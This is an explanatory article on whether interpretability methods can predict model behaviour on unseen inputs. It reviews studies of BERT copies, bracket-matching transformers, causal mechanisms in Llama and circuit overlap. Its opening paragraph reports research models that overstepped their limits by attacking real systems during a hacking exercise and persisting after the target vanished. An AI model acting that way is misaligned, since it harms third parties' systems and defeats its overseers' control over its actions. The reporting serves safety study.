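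An unreleased research model of similar ability, involved in a separate incident, behaved in much the same way. When Anthropic replayed its decision with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model attacked nothing but always began looking for simulated targets. The original incident had started after the model's assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then stopped every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone, so its persistence depended partly on the options it was given. This is evidence against both a habit too strong to interrupt and a determination to get the flag no matter what, but it does not show whether the model compared stopping with continuing or simply followed the new instruction.

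## Can a model's internals predict what it will do on unseen inputs?

Anthropic ran its replays after its models had broken into real systems. A developer would rather know before release how a model will behave on inputs unlike any in its tests. Test scores are a poor guide to this, because models with nearly equal scores can behave very differently when the inputs change.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final stage and in the order of the training examples. On an ordinary test, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the questions.

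The researchers then tried sentences that expose the heuristic of assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps like this one ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would score 50, so none of the copies had learned to handle them reliably. The copies had behaved alike on a test set, but chance events in training had produced differences that the test set did not reveal.

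*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that linked this divergence to the copies' parameters. The copies that coped better with such sentences had parameters in one basin, a region of low training error surrounded by higher error, and those that relied on the heuristic had parameters in another. The parameters therefore contained information about behaviour that the ordinary test did not reveal. But someone would still have to test a copy from each basin to find out which behaviour went with it.

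### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, since revised, tried to predict a network's behaviour from its internal workings on familiar inputs alone. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fitted the training data:

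$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \ \text{ and } \ o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

The counting rule compares only the totals. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to pair with. Every valid training string satisfied both rules and every invalid one broke both, so nothing in training favoured either. The rules disagree only on strings with equal totals in the wrong order, which the researchers kept for the final test:

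| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Familiar | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `(()(` | Familiar | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(` | New | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))((` | New | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

All the networks scored at least 99 per cent on familiar strings. On 1,000 new strings, their answers formed three clusters. Networks in one cluster accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and those in another rejected most, as the nesting rule requires. Networks in the third followed the heuristic in the last column, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket.

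This heuristic appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. These networks can't have used it on familiar strings, because it would have made them accept half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it only on familiar strings.

The clusters were not sharply separated. Only three networks rejected every new string and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, while many three-layer networks fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples could shift a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

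Counting and nesting are both compact algorithms, and neither involves search or a stored table of strings. The experiment can therefore show whether a network's internals can be used to tell which rule it follows, but not whether they can be used to tell search from lookup. Testing that would require many networks that behave the same on familiar inputs, some using search and others using lookup.

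### Reading the rule from attention

The networks classified each string at a marker placed after the last bracket. Li and colleagues examined how each attention head divided its attention among the brackets at that point. In the familiar string `())())`, the running balance $o(j) - c(j)$ goes 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2. It is negative at the third, fifth and sixth brackets, so those positions violate the nesting rule. Some heads gave all the violating positions more attention than the rest, or gave them all less. The researchers looked for heads that did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings containing both kinds of position.

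Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject more than half of the new strings. About a third of all the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so its presence was a better predictor than its absence.

Li and colleagues also made predictions about networks they had held back. They scored each method by how often it would rank a network that follows the nesting rule above one that does not, with 0.5 for guessing:

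| Basis of the prediction | Networks held back at random | All networks with one depth and weight decay held back |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random test, each network's depth, width and weight decay predicted its behaviour better than its internals did. This test was fairly easy, since a third of the networks had one layer and never learned the nesting rule. In the harder test, the compared networks had the same depth and weight decay, so the settings barely distinguished them and were bound to score near 0.5. The head's score of 0.73 is therefore more interesting, because these networks had nearly identical training and did equally well on familiar strings. It means that predictions based on the head would rank about three pairs in four correctly.

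### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

One explanation is that these heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, and found that two types of head had opposite effects.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only when the string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. All the new strings have equal numbers of each bracket, so sign-matching heads attend more to the positions that obey the rule. Evening out the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting the new strings, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads better at it. Both types of head were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, even though the sign-matching heads were suppressing that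 behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the rest of the network adds 3 to the score for rejecting a string, and a sign-matching head subtracts 1. The network still rejects the string, and would do so more firmly without the head. But if the head develops only in networks that have learned to track the running balance, finding it is good evidence that the network will reject such strings. Li and colleagues think these heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. (Leela showed the reverse, with look-ahead supporting a move that the network then did not play.)

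The finding depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the researchers classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, evening out the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. Someone who saw only familiar strings would have had a useful predictor, but could not have known which heads would support the rule on new strings and which would oppose it.

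Ablation on familiar strings would not have been enough to predict behaviour on new strings either. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, which would have suggested that the patterns hardly mattered, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. One likely reason is that familiar invalid strings always have unequal totals, so a network that can no longer check the order can still reject them by counting. Li and colleagues suggest more generally that backup mechanisms make up for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

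### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In every training sentence, these were the same word. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

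The researchers looked for heads that paid particular attention to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found one in 59 of the 79 networks. Of these 59, 76 per cent favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. The head was present in 85 per cent of the networks that favoured the rule. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67 per cent, favoured it, so finding the head raises the chance that a network favours the rule only from 67 to 76 per cent. Its absence is more informative, since only about 40 per cent of the networks without it favoured the rule. Ablating the heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and the networks still got every familiar sentence right, so the heads had no measurable role in carrying out or suppressing the rule.

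The head is a weaker clue here than in the bracket networks, perhaps because the main auxiliary is always the first one in familiar sentences. A head that attends to it might be tracking the main auxiliary or just the first one. A network's internals can be as ambiguous as its behaviour. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a similar example about translation into Spanish, which needs a masculine or feminine word for "doctor". They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that makes the network choose the masculine word could represent "doctor" or "man", and only sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't would show which.

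### Checking for a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that in the language model Llama 3 8B, features with a causal role predicted whether an answer would be right more reliably than features without one.

Researchers used five tasks: picking out the name that a sentence does not repeat, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. They then altered the prompts in ten ways that should not affect how the tasks are solved, such as using Chinese names or a different currency symbol. All ten changes made the model less accurate.

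In the names task, a prompt might state that Anna and Ben were working at a school and that Ben decided to give a book to someone. The answer is Anna. Earlier research had found that language models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has used this mechanism on a new prompt. It takes the activations that hold the position and patches them into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly:

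$$r' = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{familiar}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{new}}$$

Here $r$ stands for the activations at one place in the network, and $Q$ picks out the directions that encode the position. Everything else stays as it was in the familiar prompt. If the model answered the new prompt with the second name, the patched prompt about Anna and Ben should produce "Ben". The more often such patches give the expected result, the higher the method's estimate of the probability that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. The researcher needs to know the mechanism but not the right answer.

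Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence (the probability it gave to its output) and with a probe that they had trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The figures show how often each method would rank a correct answer above a wrong one, first on familiar prompts and then on altered ones:

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
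|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar price questions and the worst after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, and its average score was 13.84 per cent better than those of earlier methods.

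Simulation's advantage over confidence was greatest when altering the prompts caused many errors. In the countries task, familiar prompts began with one worked example, while one set of altered prompts began with two, both about cities in the same country. When both cities were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 90 to 89 per cent, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors equally well (0.93 each). When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, and confidence scored 0.74 while simulation still scored 0.93.

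Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but were weak predictors of whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Huang and colleagues run the model on the new prompt and examine the resulting activations. This can flag a doubtful answer, but a developer cannot use it to learn in advance which prompts will cause trouble. Li and colleagues use only familiar inputs to predict how a network will treat a whole class of new ones. This is harder, and they did it in much smaller networks whose possible rules they already knew.

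Li and colleagues show that a feature can predict behaviour without producing it. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that many features predict success on familiar prompts, and that those with a causal role are more likely to keep predicting it when the prompts change.

Li and colleagues compare this to red hair, which studies have linked to how people respond to painkillers. Hair colour can help a doctor predict the response, but dyeing someone's hair would not change it. Similarly, a developer might remove the sign-matching heads to eliminate the nesting rule, because the heads indicate the rule, but removing them would make it stronger. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a researcher could predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to earlier training runs, without knowing what produces the property. Prediction is enough to decide whether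 to trust a model on a new kind of input, but repairing the model requires knowing what causes its behaviour.

Neither study compares search with lookup. Huang and colleagues describe the countries task as a lookup table and the names and price tasks as short algorithms, but they do not compare two ways of solving the same task.

### Tests on larger models

Researchers extended this work to larger networks in 2026. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers, using pictures of seven kinds of thing in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three styles and kept the fourth for testing. For each kind of thing and each training style, they extracted the circuit (the units and connections) that the classifier used. They then compared circuits across styles:

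$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and $c$ is the number of classes. The score is high if a classifier uses similar circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in cartoons, and a different circuit for horses.

The classifiers' ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the fourth style. The best measure based only on activations reached 0.58. But the classifiers differed in design and training method, and their behaviour on familiar pictures did not match. Ranking them by accuracy on familiar styles gave a correlation of 0.73, so an ordinary test would have revealed much of the difference between them.

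de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 language models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The models were good at sums written in numerals, with a median accuracy of 87.4 per cent, but much worse at the same sums in words (36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 in Spanish and 6.8 in Italian). For each format, the researchers found the 1 per cent of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Their figures imply that about 25 per cent of these units were the same for English words as for numerals, compared with 14 per cent for Spanish and 13 per cent for Italian.

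Models with more overlap did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), though the relationship in Italian was not statistically significant. For individual sums, the overlap predicted failure better than success. Models almost always gave a wrong answer when a sum in words hardly engaged the numeral units, and they were still often wrong, though less so, when it did engage them.

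A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its next token, often did as well or better. In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues found that the use of the numeral units and uncertainty accounted for similar shares of the variation in correctness for English (11.0 and 11.9 per cent), but for Spanish the shares were 5.3 and 20.4 per cent. They also stress that shared units do not show which algorithm the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues found that the important arithmetic units in a closely related model hold heuristics, so the model might solve a sum written in words by using the same heuristics.

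*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference that applies the idea to much harder problems. Entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. The organisers write each solution as a short program, which lets them calculate the right answer to every altered version. Entrants may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities.

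The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty 69 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the difference between the methods may be due to chance. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026. A correct prediction would not show how the model handles the altered problems, since it might use a compact algorithm, heuristics that happen to cover the new numbers, or a search in its written reasoning.
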